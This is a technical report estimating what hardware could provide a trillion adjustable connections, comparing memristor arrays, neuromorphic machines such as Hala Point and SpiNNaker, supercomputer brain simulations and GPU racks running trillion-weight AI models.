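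Stacking could add devices without lengthening the wires much. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* describes vertical designs in which a memristor forms wherever an upright electrode passes through a horizontal sheet of metal. As in flash memory, one demanding patterning step makes the holes for all the layers at once. Researchers have built these structures with several oxides, but a computing chip would also need a way to select and measure devices on every layer.

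### Networks that assemble themselves

Some researchers want to avoid precise patterning. Rager and Webster, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe networks made by placing a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. When the liquid dries, the wires lie across one another at random, and many of the crossings behave like memristors. The process needs no high-precision printing, so it could be much cheaper than making a chip.

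*Fused-MemBrain* (Cipollini, Greatorex and colleagues, 2024) proposes depositing a material of this kind on top of silicon neurons. Each neuron would have one electrode that collects current from the material and another that sends pulses back into it. The material would replace the circuits that normally connect neurons and take up much of a neuromorphic chip's area. It might also suit sparse, irregular networks, which leave most of a crossbar's crossings unused.

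So far this is only a simulation of about one square millimetre of material. Cipollini and colleagues divided the material into squares 25 micrometres wide and modelled the links between neighbouring squares as memristors, which gives fewer than 5,000 adjustable links.

The main objection is that nobody can set the connections individually. Current between two neurons spreads through the material along many paths, so strengthening one connection also changes others. Cipollini and colleagues accept losing direct control of the connections and rely on the material to organise itself, although they can still adjust the neurons and choose where to place them. In their model, a steady voltage also drives each link towards the same final conductance, whatever its earlier value, so earlier changes to the link do not last.

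Real nanowire networks have similar limits. Rager and Webster say that their memory is mostly short-term, that every device is different, and that no training method yet works purely by changing the network's own connections. Researchers usually leave the network unchanged and train only a small layer that reads its outputs. The trained system can recognise images, but its crossings are still not separately adjustable. A cheap film with a trillion crossings would therefore not meet the specification for a trillion variable-strength connections unless someone finds a way to control each crossing.

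### From millions of devices to a trillion

Laboratory tests of a single good device show how fast it switches and that its material can hold intermediate strengths. The chips from IBM and the NeuRRAM team are better evidence because they include the variation between millions of devices and the circuits needed to use them. A simulation of NeuRRAM that included only random shifts in conductance and the limits of the converters overestimated the chip's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.3 percentage points, which shows why complete measurements matter.

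A failure rate of 1% doesn't rule out a much larger machine. A trillion connections would include ten billion faulty ones, but a neuron with 10,000 connections would have only about 100 of them, and the networks on these chips already tolerate faults at that rate. Faults in shared parts are worse because a broken row wire can disable hundreds of connections at once, and a broken link between cores can isolate thousands.

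Tests on a few million devices also reveal little about rare faults. If a fault never appears among 3 million devices, its true rate could still be about one in a million, so a machine with a trillion devices could have a million such faults. This would hardly matter if each fault only weakened one connection, but if each caused a short circuit that disabled a whole core, the machine could lose up to one core in fifteen.

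These chips also have not shown that so many devices can learn together. Engineers trained the networks for NeuRRAM and the IBM chips in software, then loaded the results onto the chips. Each HERMES chip needs calibration only once, whatever network it runs, so this approach should scale to many chips. NeuRRAM's layer-by-layer retraining would be much harder to use on a machine of that size because it requires a software copy of the network and measurements from every chip.

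## Neuromorphic machines built so far

Digital neuromorphic machines have many more connections than the laboratory chips because most of these machines store connection strengths in ordinary memory rather than in new devices. Intel rates its Hala Point machine at 128 billion connections, about an eighth of a trillion, and the older SpiNNaker might handle up to 230 billion if its neurons are very simple. These figures are maximums, and researchers have mostly run networks with far fewer connections.

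| Year | Machine | Chips | Neurons | Connections | Bits per connection | Power | Speed relative to biology | Strengths change during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Neurogrid | 16 | 1 million | billions | shared strengths | 3 watts | 1 | no |
| 2014 | TrueNorth | 1 | 1 million | 256 million | 1, plus four shared strengths per neuron | 0.065 watts | 1 | no |
| 2010s | BrainScaleS | 1 uncut wafer | nearly 200,000 | 44 million | 4 | – | 10,000 | yes |
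| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 57,600 | 23 to 230 million | 12 to 230 billion | 16 | up to 100 kilowatts | 1 | yes, in software |
| 2020 | Pohoiki Springs | 768 | 100 million | about 100 billion | up to 9 | under 500 watts | – | yes |
| 2024 | Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 9 | up to 2,600 watts | 20 | yes |
| 2025 | SpiNNaker2, at Sandia | 1,152 | at least 150 million | depends on software | depends on software | – | 1 | yes, in software |
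| 2025 | Darwin Monkey | 960 | over 2 billion | at least 96 billion | – | 2,000 watts | – | yes |
| 2025 | DarwinWafer | 64 on one wafer | 150 million | 6.4 billion | – | 100 watts | – | yes |
| Announced 2023 | DeepSouth | – | – | – | – | – | – | planned |

Dashes mark missing figures, and "yes" in the last column means only that the hardware supports learning. The connections in TrueNorth and Stanford University's Neurogrid don't have individually variable strengths. In TrueNorth, each connection is on or off, and each neuron has four strengths to share among all its inputs.

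SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons and their connections entirely in software on ordinary Arm processors. Engineers switched on the full machine of a million processor cores on 2 November 2018 (Feldman, 2018, *Neuromorphic Supercomputer Hits a Million Cores*). The Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes explains in an interview that such systems save energy by putting processors to sleep until a spike arrives (Scallan, 2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*). Manchester later worked with Dresden on the SpiNNaker2 chip.

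### How a spike crosses a Loihi 2 chip

Hala Point uses Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which has about 120 small cores. Each core has its own memory, and no memory serves the whole chip. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, describe how a spike travels between cores:

1. At each time step, a short program updates every neuron's voltage using the input that has arrived, and checks whether the neuron fires.
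2. If it fires, the core sends a message to each destination. The message contains a chip number, a core number and an index.
3. The index points to a list in the receiving core's memory. Each entry in the list holds a connection's strength, its delay and the number of a neuron on that core.
4. The core adds the strength to that neuron's input total for the time step when the delay ends.

The message can be short because it doesn't identify the sending neuron or the final targets. One message can also serve many connections if they all lead to the same core.

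Learning requires further steps. On Intel's chips, the core keeps a trace for each neuron involved, which is a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then fades. At regular intervals, a learning circuit reads the traces and the old strength, calculates a change and writes the new strength back to memory. Users can program the rule. A common one is

change = a × (sender's trace when the receiver fires) − b × (receiver's trace when the sender fires)

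Suppose a trace jumps to 1 and halves every 10 milliseconds, and a is 8. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, the connection strengthens by 4 levels. If the receiver fires first, the connection weakens. The rule thus strengthens connections whose spikes seem to have helped the receiver fire.

Darwin3, the chip in Darwin Monkey and DarwinWafer, has a similar layout. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid of cores with their own instruction set, so users can program different kinds of neuron. The chip compresses its connection lists by exploiting regular patterns in the wiring, and can shift memory between uses. Its messages use relative addresses, and relays inside the chip forward spikes over long distances. Zhejiang University, whose researchers developed the chip with Zhijiang Laboratory, says it can learn in real time. Zhu and colleagues leave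 richer forms of learning on the wafer to future work.

### Scaling the machines to a trillion

Dividing a trillion by each machine's connection count gives the number of machines needed.

| Machine | Machines for 10¹² connections | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 8 | 9,000 | 20 kilowatts |
| Darwin Monkey | 10 | 10,000 | 21 kilowatts |
| DarwinWafer | 156 | 10,000 | 16 kilowatts |
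| SpiNNaker | 4 to 87 | 250,000 to 5 million | 0.4 to 9 megawatts |
| BrainScaleS | 22,700 | 22,700 wafers | – |

The Hala Point figures come from Intel (2024), which says each machine is about the size of a microwave oven. Based on Intel's rated capacity, a trillion-connection machine would fit in one cabinet.

However, Hala Point's rating of 128 billion connections leaves almost no memory for variable strengths. The machine has 140,544 cores, and Wang and colleagues report 128 kilobytes of connection memory per core. That makes 18.4 gigabytes in total, or 1.15 bits per connection. The rating is therefore possible only if most connections are simply on or off, or if many of them share a stored strength, as in some image-recognition networks. If every connection had its own 8-bit strength and nothing else used the memory, Hala Point would hold about 18 billion connections. A trillion would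 then take 54 machines, with 63,000 chips and a power draw of up to 141 kilowatts. At 5 bits per connection, it would take 34 machines.

Intel's efficiency test is consistent with this lower figure. The test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, with 8-bit connection strengths. Removing nine out of ten connections left about 6.2 billion, a twentieth of the rated number.

Neuron counts can also make these machines seem more brain-like than they are. Intel compares Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons to an owl's brain, but at the machine's rated capacity each neuron has only 111 connections on average. Darwin Monkey's neurons average about 43. The trillion-connection machine needs 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. At 1,000 per neuron, Hala Point's rated capacity would support 128 million neurons.

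Simple multiplication also leaves out communication between chips. Hala Point can move 3.5 petabytes a second between cores but only 5 terabytes a second between chips, 700 times less. Suppose a billion neurons had 1,000 connections each, scattered at random over 9,000 chips. Each spike would have to reach about 950 chips. If every neuron fired ten times a second and each message took 4 bytes, the traffic would be 38 terabytes a second. Eight Hala Points can carry 40 terabytes a second between chips, but most messages would pass through many chips and use bandwidth at every step. The traffic would also have to cross the cables between the eight machines, which Intel's figure doesn't include. Random wiring would therefore overload the system at that firing rate, so the designer would have to place most of each neuron's targets on the same chip or nearby ones.

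DarwinWafer is an attempt to reduce this problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that links across circuit boards are orders of magnitude slower and less efficient than links on a chip, so they bonded 64 separately made chips to a 300-millimetre silicon disc that carries the wiring between them. Testing the chips before bonding them avoids much of the defect problem of an uncut wafer. The disc warps during assembly, so spring-loaded pins connect it to the main board. No chip exceeded 36°C at about 100 watts. A trillion connections would still need 156 such wafers, connected by slower links.

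The 156 wafers are also far more than the two or three needed to store the connection strengths in the densest current SRAM. DarwinWafer's chips use an older 22-nanometre process, and much of their area holds other circuits.

Timing also gets harder as these machines grow, because they usually work in steps, and a step can't end until the slowest chip has finished. DarwinWafer divides its chips into groups, each with its own timing controller, and a master controller coordinates the groups. A larger machine would need more levels of coordination, all of which would have to fit within about a millisecond.

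The power figures may be too high for a machine running at brain speed. At its peak, Intel's machine processes 380 trillion connections a second, using each of its 128 billion connections about 3,000 times a second, while the specified rate is at most 10. Dividing the maximum power by the peak rate gives 6.8 picojoules per event, so a trillion connections used ten times a second would need only 68 watts for the events. The rest of the 20 kilowatts would be for unneeded speed or for keeping idle chips switched on, so the total at brain speed would probably depend mostly on idle power.

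Zhu and colleagues report that DarwinWafer uses 4.9 picojoules per event, peaks at 64 trillion events a second and draws 100 watts. These figures can't all describe the same workload, because at 4.9 picojoules per event the peak rate would take 314 watts.

### Networks that don't fit

BrainScaleS shows why a machine can run out of usable connections long before it runs out of connection circuits. It preceded the BrainScaleS-2 chip described earlier and has its circuits on an uncut wafer. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) describes 384 identical blocks, each with 512 neuron circuits and 114,688 connection circuits. Each neuron circuit has only 224 inputs. Users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with up to 14,336 inputs, but this leaves fewer neurons available.

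Spikes travel along horizontal and vertical wires that cross the wafer. To keep the signals clean, the designers put switches at only some of the places where the wires could join. At the entrances to the connection circuits, they built only one in eight of the possible switches. Software has to find a route for every connection in the network. Any connection it can't route is left out, which changes the network that the machine runs but doesn't slow it down.

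Vogginger and Mayr tested this with random networks, in which every pair of neurons has the same chance of a connection:

| Chance of a connection | Neurons | Connections in the network | Share of the wafer's 44 million | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 0.36 million | 0.8% | losses begin |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 million | 2.3% | more than 10% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 0.8 million | 1.8% | losses begin |
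| 5% | 10,000 | 5 million | 11% | more than 25% |
| 5% | 14,000 | 9.8 million | 22% | 20% |

Some of these losses come from the first-generation mapping software, and Vogginger and Mayr expect the newer version to do better. They also calculate that, if the sparse switches were not a constraint, a network with a 1% chance of connection could grow to about 13,000 neurons with almost no loss, though it would still use only 4% of the wafer's connections. Dense networks can fill the hardware much better, and networks wired like real brains, with mostly local connections, might too. Random networks are a hard test for this kind of machine, but the result shows that it can't provide 44 million connections for every network a user might want.

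BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times as fast as biology, but it can't use that speed to make up for its shortfall in connections, because each connection has its own physical circuit.

### A fruit fly on twelve chips

The fruit fly gives a better test of digital machines because researchers have mapped its whole brain. Wang and colleagues put this map of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on Loihi 2. They first merged synapses that join the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections. Although a single chip is rated to hold that many connections, the network needed 12 chips.

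Wang and colleagues' first attempt needed 20. It kept a separate entry for every connection, and some neurons have so many inputs (up to 10,356) that their entries wouldn't fit in any core. The team had to cut these neurons to 4,096 inputs each and rescale the connection strengths.

Many inputs to a neuron have the same strength, so the second attempt let all inputs of equal strength share one entry. This works because a spike has the same effect on the receiving neuron whichever of those inputs it came from. Sharing cut the largest number of entries for one neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole network fitted on 12 chips. It also increases traffic, since a firing neuron must now send a separate message for every connection. More importantly for a brain-like machine, the method only works if strengths stay fixed. With learning, two connections that start out equal soon differ and need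 separate entries.

| Basis | Connections per chip | Chips for 10¹² | Hala Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's rating | 111 million | 9,000 | 8 |
| Separate 8-bit strengths, nothing else stored | 16 million | 63,000 | 54 |
| Fruit fly, shared entries | 1.25 million | 800,000 | 690 |
| Fruit fly, separate entries | 0.75 million | 1.3 million | 1,160 |

At Hala Point's maximum power, the last two rows would take 1.8 and 3 megawatts.

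I think these two rows are pessimistic but much closer to current practice than the rating. The shared version used only 56% of its cores' memory because it hit a limit on the size of the programs that send out spikes. Better software or a small change to the chip could probably pack the network more tightly. Even so, the memory in use comes to about 57 bits per connection, of which the strength takes 9. The rest mostly records where spikes should go, which fits the earlier estimate that unrestricted wiring takes several times as much memory as the strengths.

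The chips simulated the fly's brain quickly when few neurons were active. When Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, only about 0.3% of the brain's neurons responded. The chips simulated one second of this activity in 0.054 seconds with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and in 0.012 seconds with steps of 1 millisecond. A conventional simulation took 4.4 seconds. The firing rates broadly matched the conventional simulation's, and the main differences came from limiting the strongest connections to 9 bits and simplifying how the stimulus reached the neurons.

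With all the neurons firing, the speed dropped sharply:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Time for one second of activity, 0.1-millisecond steps | Time in 1-millisecond steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| 1 | 0.28 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| 5 | 0.95 seconds | 0.76 seconds |
| 10 | 1.75 seconds | 1.41 seconds |
| 40 | 5.79 seconds | 4.80 seconds |

The system therefore runs at least as fast as biology at 5 spikes a second but not at 10, the top of the specification. In the fastest case, the 12 chips handled about 125 million events a second, or about 10 million per chip. Intel's peak rate works out to 330 billion per chip, some 30,000 times more. The two figures measure different things, because the peak rate probably assumes that each message triggers a long run of neighbouring entries, while here each message triggered only one. But a brain's wiring is irregular,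 so the lower figure is more relevant to a brain-like machine.

### Memory without enough processing

SpiNNaker has the opposite problem to Hala Point. It keeps its connection lists in DRAM, with 128 megabytes beside each chip, or about 7.4 terabytes in total. At the usual 4 bytes per connection, which covers the strength, the delay and the target, it has had enough storage for 1.8 trillion connections since 2018.

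Its processors can't work through that many in real time. *A Bandwidth Efficient Emulator of Biologically Relevant Spiking Neural Networks on FPGA* gives 0.8 to 16 million connections for a board with four SpiNNaker chips, depending on how complicated the neurons are. The memory on such a board could hold about 130 million. Scaling the paper's range to 57,600 chips gives the 12 to 230 billion connections in the table of machines. This is optimistic because it assumes communication between boards never slows the machine down.

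SpiNNaker2 has 152 faster processors and 2 gigabytes of DRAM per chip. The 1,152-chip machine at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, could store more than half a trillion connections at 4 bytes each. Storage capacity is again a poor guide to how many it could use at brain speed. Still, these two machines suggest a more promising balance of memory and processing for a trillion connections than Hala Point's. Most connection strengths would be stored in DRAM, with enough processing beside it to use each one a few times a second.

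### Work done on the large machines

The largest machines have mostly run networks well below their rated capacity. Intel tested Hala Point's efficiency by feeding random noise into the network described above, and measured 15 trillion operations a second per watt. That figure probably includes operations the chips skipped, since the machine's overall speed of 20 quadrillion operations a second is far higher than the number of connections it can process a second. The test shows that the hardware can run a large, regular network efficiently, but not that the network did anything useful.

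Intel says that Hala Point isn't intended for modelling brains. Its first user was Sandia National Laboratories, which already had a 50-million-neuron version of Pohoiki Springs. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* lists plans to use Hala Point for physics calculations, climate models and device design. Craig Vineyard, who leads the work, said in 2024 that his group was still developing algorithms that could use a system of that size. Sandia also produced the fruit-fly simulation, but it used 12 chips on a smaller board, about 1% of the number in Hala Point.

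Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of the DeepSeek language model that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. The university also says the machine has simulated the brains of a roundworm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque "at different neuron scales". It gives no sizes, speeds or measures of accuracy for the language model or the simulations, so it is hard to judge how much of the machine they used.

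Zhu and colleagues fitted two copies of a zebrafish brain model, each with 70,000 neurons and 640,000 connections, on one DarwinWafer chip. Their mouse model has 9.5 million neurons and 500 million connections. It is spread over 32 chips rated for a combined 3.2 billion connections, so it uses 16% of their capacity. At that density, a trillion connections would take 64,000 chips, or 1,000 wafers, compared with 156 wafers if every rated connection were used.

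The mouse model is also much smaller than a mouse brain, with about an eighth of the neurons and at most 0.25% of the synapses. Its neurons have an average of 53 connections each. Zhu and colleagues compared the wiring on the chips with that of the original brain and found correlations of 0.645 for the mouse and 0.896 for the zebrafish. Vogginger and Mayr read such differences as a measure of lost connections. The correlations measure only the wiring, so they don't show whether the simulated mouse brain behaved like a real one. Zhu and colleagues don't report how fast the mouse simulation ran.

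One of the most common tests of brain-simulation hardware is a model of a small patch of human cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The test is demanding because the average neuron has nearly 4,000 connections, as in a real brain. Several kinds of hardware can now run the model faster than real time, but a trillion connections is more than 3,000 times as many as it contains.

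### DeepSouth

DeepSouth was meant to be the first supercomputer able to simulate networks on the scale of the human brain. Western Sydney University's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* announced in December 2023 that it would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, with a target of April 2024 for starting operation. It would use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), commercial chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. Researchers can change the neuron model or the learning rule on an FPGA without designing a new chip, but the same circuit takes more area and power than it would on a custom chip.

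At 228 trillion operations a second, a machine with a trillion connections could use each one 228 times a second, more than 20 times the top rate in the specification. A machine with as many connections as a human brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, could use each one only about 0.2 to 2 times a second. The announcement doesn't give the number of neurons or connections in DeepSouth, so it isn't possible to tell whether it would have enough memory for either number of connections. It also gives no power figure.

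No public report appears to show DeepSouth running at its announced scale. CogniGron (2024), a research centre at the University of Groningen, advertised a talk on 23 April 2024 by the project's leader, André van Schaik, titled "DeepSouth, the first brain-scale supercomputer", but the notice isn't evidence that the machine had run at that scale. Van Schaik directed the Sydney centre until 2024 and now directs a new one in Manchester, according to the University of Manchester. His move doesn't mean the project failed, and the machine may have run without much publicity. Until someone publishes measurements, 228 trillion operations a second is best treated as a design target.

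## Brain simulations and trillion-weight AI models on ordinary hardware

Ordinary computers have stored networks of more than a trillion adjustable connections since 2009. The first of these networks simulated spiking neurons on supercomputers and ran much slower than a brain. AI models of the same size came later and run fast, but they resemble brains less. A neuromorphic machine has to improve on both to be worth building.

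### Spiking simulations on supercomputers

In 2009, IBM simulated 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses on Blue Gene/P, a supercomputer with 147,456 processor cores. Eryilmaz and colleagues report that the simulation ran 83 times slower than real time and used an estimated 2.9 megawatts. Each synapse's strength could change individually through learning, so the simulation had ten times as many adjustable connections as a trillion-connection machine.

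The wiring made a large difference to speed. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists another network on the same computer, modelled on a cat's visual cortex, that ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing. The paper gives this network 0.887 trillion synapses, which looks like an error, since IBM's paper gives 8.87 trillion.

IBM's 2012 simulation on the Sequoia supercomputer had about 530 billion neurons (six times as many as a human brain) and 137 trillion synapses, and ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. The network copied the design of the TrueNorth chip, in which each neuron has 256 inputs and each connection is either on or off, so despite its size, the simulation is weaker evidence for variable-strength connections than the 2009 run.

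*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a Fudan University model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second. The paper's average connection counts for each brain region add up to only about 24 trillion, perhaps because the larger figure counts each connection twice, once for each of the two kinds of receptor it acts through.

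The mouse cortex simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer is far smaller but much more detailed. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments and that the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. Most of the other models treat a neuron as a single point, so synapse count alone is a poor measure of how much computation a simulation requires.

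The closest match to a trillion-connection machine is a network that Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). It had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, each stored individually across 1,024 GPUs. Each neuron had 11,250 inputs and fired about 8 times a second. A version with 0.97 trillion synapses took 384 GPUs, which would draw roughly 200 kilowatts, judging by the power of the whole computer.

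*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent run, a simulation of a human-brain model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It used 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The main calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't state how much brain activity this covered, so the simulation's speed relative to biology is unclear.

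| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IBM, Blue Gene/P | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 83 | 2.9 megawatts |
| 2012 | IBM, Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion, on or off | about 1,500 | about 8 megawatts |
| 2014 | NEST, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,482 | about 13 megawatts |
| 2022 | Fudan's Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | – |
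| 2025 | Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 10 million | 26 billion | 32 | about 30 megawatts |
| 2025 | NEST GPU, Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | – | about 0.6 megawatts |
| 2026 | CerebroSim, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | – |

Dashes mark missing figures. The power figures for Sequoia, the K computer and Fugaku are for the whole computer under a standard test, and a brain simulation may draw less.

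Germany's JUPITER supercomputer doesn't yet belong in the table. Golosio and colleagues only project, based on measurements from Leonardo, that JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that researchers had already demonstrated one there.

### Connections that the computer doesn't store

A synapse count can also mislead if the computer never stores the synapses. Feng and colleagues explain that if a model draws its connections at random and never changes them, the computer can discard them and regenerate them from the same starting number whenever a neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, combining this method with a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich used regeneration to simulate almost 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, although one second of brain activity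 took 50 days.

Regeneration can't work for connections that learn, because strengths changed by experience have to be stored. Golosio and colleagues say that Fudan's model doesn't store individual synapses either. The full LineShine run may have stored its synapses, since it needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 27 bytes of memory per synapse. But its synaptic strengths were fixed, as were those in the Fudan and Fugaku models. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

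These simulations also provide little evidence about whether a computer can reproduce what a brain does. Lu and colleagues matched their model to brain scans with an average correlation of 0.93, but they fitted it using a smaller network of 200 million neurons with about 100 connections each. Since a smaller network can achieve such a match, the match isn't evidence that the trillions of extra connections are right. Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain could fit on Fugaku, but says that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. In Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman*, Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex says that researchers can make brain-sized simulations but can't simulate a brain.

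### Why spikes and memory set the speed

A large simulation divides its neurons among many processes, each running on its own group of processor cores. Each process repeats much the same cycle as a core of a Loihi 2 chip, usually once for every 0.1 or 1 millisecond of simulated brain activity.

The processes in a brain simulation send each other huge numbers of tiny messages listing which neurons have fired. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average process sends spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. The network links reach full speed with messages of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small may use only 4.4% of the available bandwidth.

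Feng and colleagues reduce the waste by combining messages going the same way and forwarding them through intermediate processes. They also make use of the delays in biological axons. A spike in their model takes 76 time steps to arrive on average, so most messages can travel while the processors do other work. The program ran 59% to 262% faster with these methods than with standard communication software.

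Once the spikes arrive, memory access limits the simulation's speed. Each connection requires a read from an unpredictable place in memory, followed by only one or two additions. If two threads of the program add to the same neuron at once, one can also overwrite the other's result. Programs usually prevent this with locks that make one thread wait. Feng and colleagues instead give each thread its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place.

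Even with these improvements, the simulation performed 24 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, about 1.1% of its processors' theoretical peak. The same computer reaches about 80% of its peak on the test used to rank supercomputers, according to *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026). Faster arithmetic would therefore do almost nothing to speed up a brain simulation.

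Adding more computers helps only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues spread a simulation of half a brain across 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because each node's share of the computing was too small to fill the time it spent waiting for messages.

Fudan's results point to the same problem. When the firing rate rose from 7 to 30 spikes a second, the time needed to simulate one second rose only from 65 to 119 seconds. A straight line through these figures suggests that the simulation would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired, probably because it must update the neurons and coordinate the GPUs at every step.

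At 30 spikes a second, the Fudan system handled about 12 trillion synaptic events per second of computing time, or 6 trillion if the lower synapse count is correct. The trillion-connection machine needs at most 10 trillion. Supercomputers therefore already have roughly the necessary throughput, but they reached it while simulating a network too large to run in real time. With a trillion connections, each GPU would have much less work to do, but messages would still have to arrive within about a millisecond.

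### AI models with a trillion weights

The adjustable numbers in an AI model are also called weights. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number calculated from the total. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Google trained a language model with 1.6 trillion weights in 2021, and models of about this size are now commercial products. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026 by the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion weights.

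Mistral's model uses only 49 billion of its weights (4.7%) for each token (a word or part of a word). Its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. If the model writes 100 tokens a second for one user, it uses each weight about 4.7 times a second on average. That is within the range of 0.1 to 10 uses a second required by the brain-scale specification.

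A single cabinet is enough to run such a model. Nvidia's specification for the GB300 NVL72 lists 72 GPUs with about 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a total read speed of 576 terabytes a second. A trillion 8-bit strengths take one terabyte. If they are spread evenly over the GPUs:

576 terabytes a second ÷ 1 terabyte = 576 complete reads a second

The rack can therefore read every strength 58 times as often as the top of the specification requires.

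| What the rack stores for each connection | Total | Share of memory | Complete reads a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit strength | 1 terabyte | 5% | 576 |
| 8-bit strength and 30-bit target | 4.75 terabytes | 23% | 121 |
| Weight and training data, 16 bytes | 16 terabytes | 77% | 36 |

The last row covers a common training method that stores a precise copy of each weight and running averages of its recent adjustments. The rack could therefore hold the data needed to adjust all trillion weights, but training such a model from scratch involves so much arithmetic that it takes thousands of GPUs.

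Four of the rack's GPUs are enough to store the connection strengths alone, and they can read every strength 32 times a second. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack has a specified read speed of nearly 1,600 terabytes a second. At that speed, it could read a trillion strengths every millisecond, so it could update every connection at every step, whether or not neurons spike.

These figures assume that the connections form regular blocks, as they do in AI models. In an irregular spiking network, each spike triggers thousands of separate additions to scattered neurons. If each connection is used ten times a second, each of the 72 GPUs would have to make 140 billion such additions a second. The older GPUs in Fudan's system averaged less than 1 billion each. Newer GPUs are several times faster, but better hardware and software together would have to close a more than 100-fold gap. At one use a second,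 the gap is about 16-fold, which looks much more achievable.

Communication should be easier in one rack than on a supercomputer. With 10⁹ neurons firing ten times a second, sending every spike to all the GPUs would take about 3 terabytes a second, just over 2% of the 130 terabytes a second that the rack's internal links can carry. Each GPU would also hold 14 to 140 of a neuron's connections side by side, so each message would serve more connections than on a supercomputer. Nobody appears to have published a real-time test of such a network on one rack.

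### Power compared with brains and neuromorphic machines

The GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts at full load. The share of a brain's power that corresponds to a trillion connections is 0.02 to 0.2 watts, so the rack uses roughly 700,000 to 7 million times as much. Hala Point, an existing neuromorphic machine, would need up to 141 kilowatts for a trillion separate 8-bit connection strengths, about the same as the rack. The rack would have 95% of its memory left over after storing them.

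The rack would look worse on energy per use. At full speed it spends about 240 picojoules for each strength it reads, compared with Hala Point's 6.8 picojoules per event at its peak. AI companies reduce the energy per use by processing many users' tokens together, so the GPU reads each weight once and uses it many times. A machine simulating one brain has only one stream of spikes, so it can't share memory reads this way. The case for neuromorphic hardware is therefore strongest where a single network must run continuously with few active neurons and the chips draw little power when idle.

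### Whether a weight counts as a synapse

Comparing AI weights to synapses is reasonable in terms of number and precision. Companies often run models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, which have 16 or 256 levels, and the highest estimate for a synapse in the hippocampus is about 26 levels. Eryilmaz and colleagues cite a digit-recognition test in which 5-bit weights gave 89.4% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for 64-bit weights. However, the network was trained with 64-bit weights, so the result supports 5-bit precision only for running a network that has already been trained.

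A weight also does a synapse's most basic job, setting how strongly one unit affects another. Learning changes the weights, and a model's knowledge is spread across them much as memories seem to be spread across synapses. For anyone who cares mainly about useful behaviour, a further argument is that trillion-weight models can write software and solve mathematical problems better than a spiking network of any size.

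Synapses differ from the weights in a language model mainly in timing and wiring. Each synapse acts after its own delay, and its effect fades over milliseconds and can depend on how recently it was last active. A language model's weights have no such history, and the model applies the same weights to every token.

Brain simulations and AI models differ substantially in their wiring. In a typical block of an AI model's weights, every input connects to every output, so a weight's position shows what it connects. A brain with 10⁸ neurons uses only about one in 10,000 of its 10¹⁶ possible connections, so a simulation has to record the target of each connection it uses. This takes 27 bits, several times as many as the connection's strength. A trillion synapses can therefore describe a much more varied network than a trillion weights in regular blocks. An AI model could in principle match that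 network by including all 10¹⁶ possible connections and setting the unwanted weights to zero in training, but it would be far too large for the rack.

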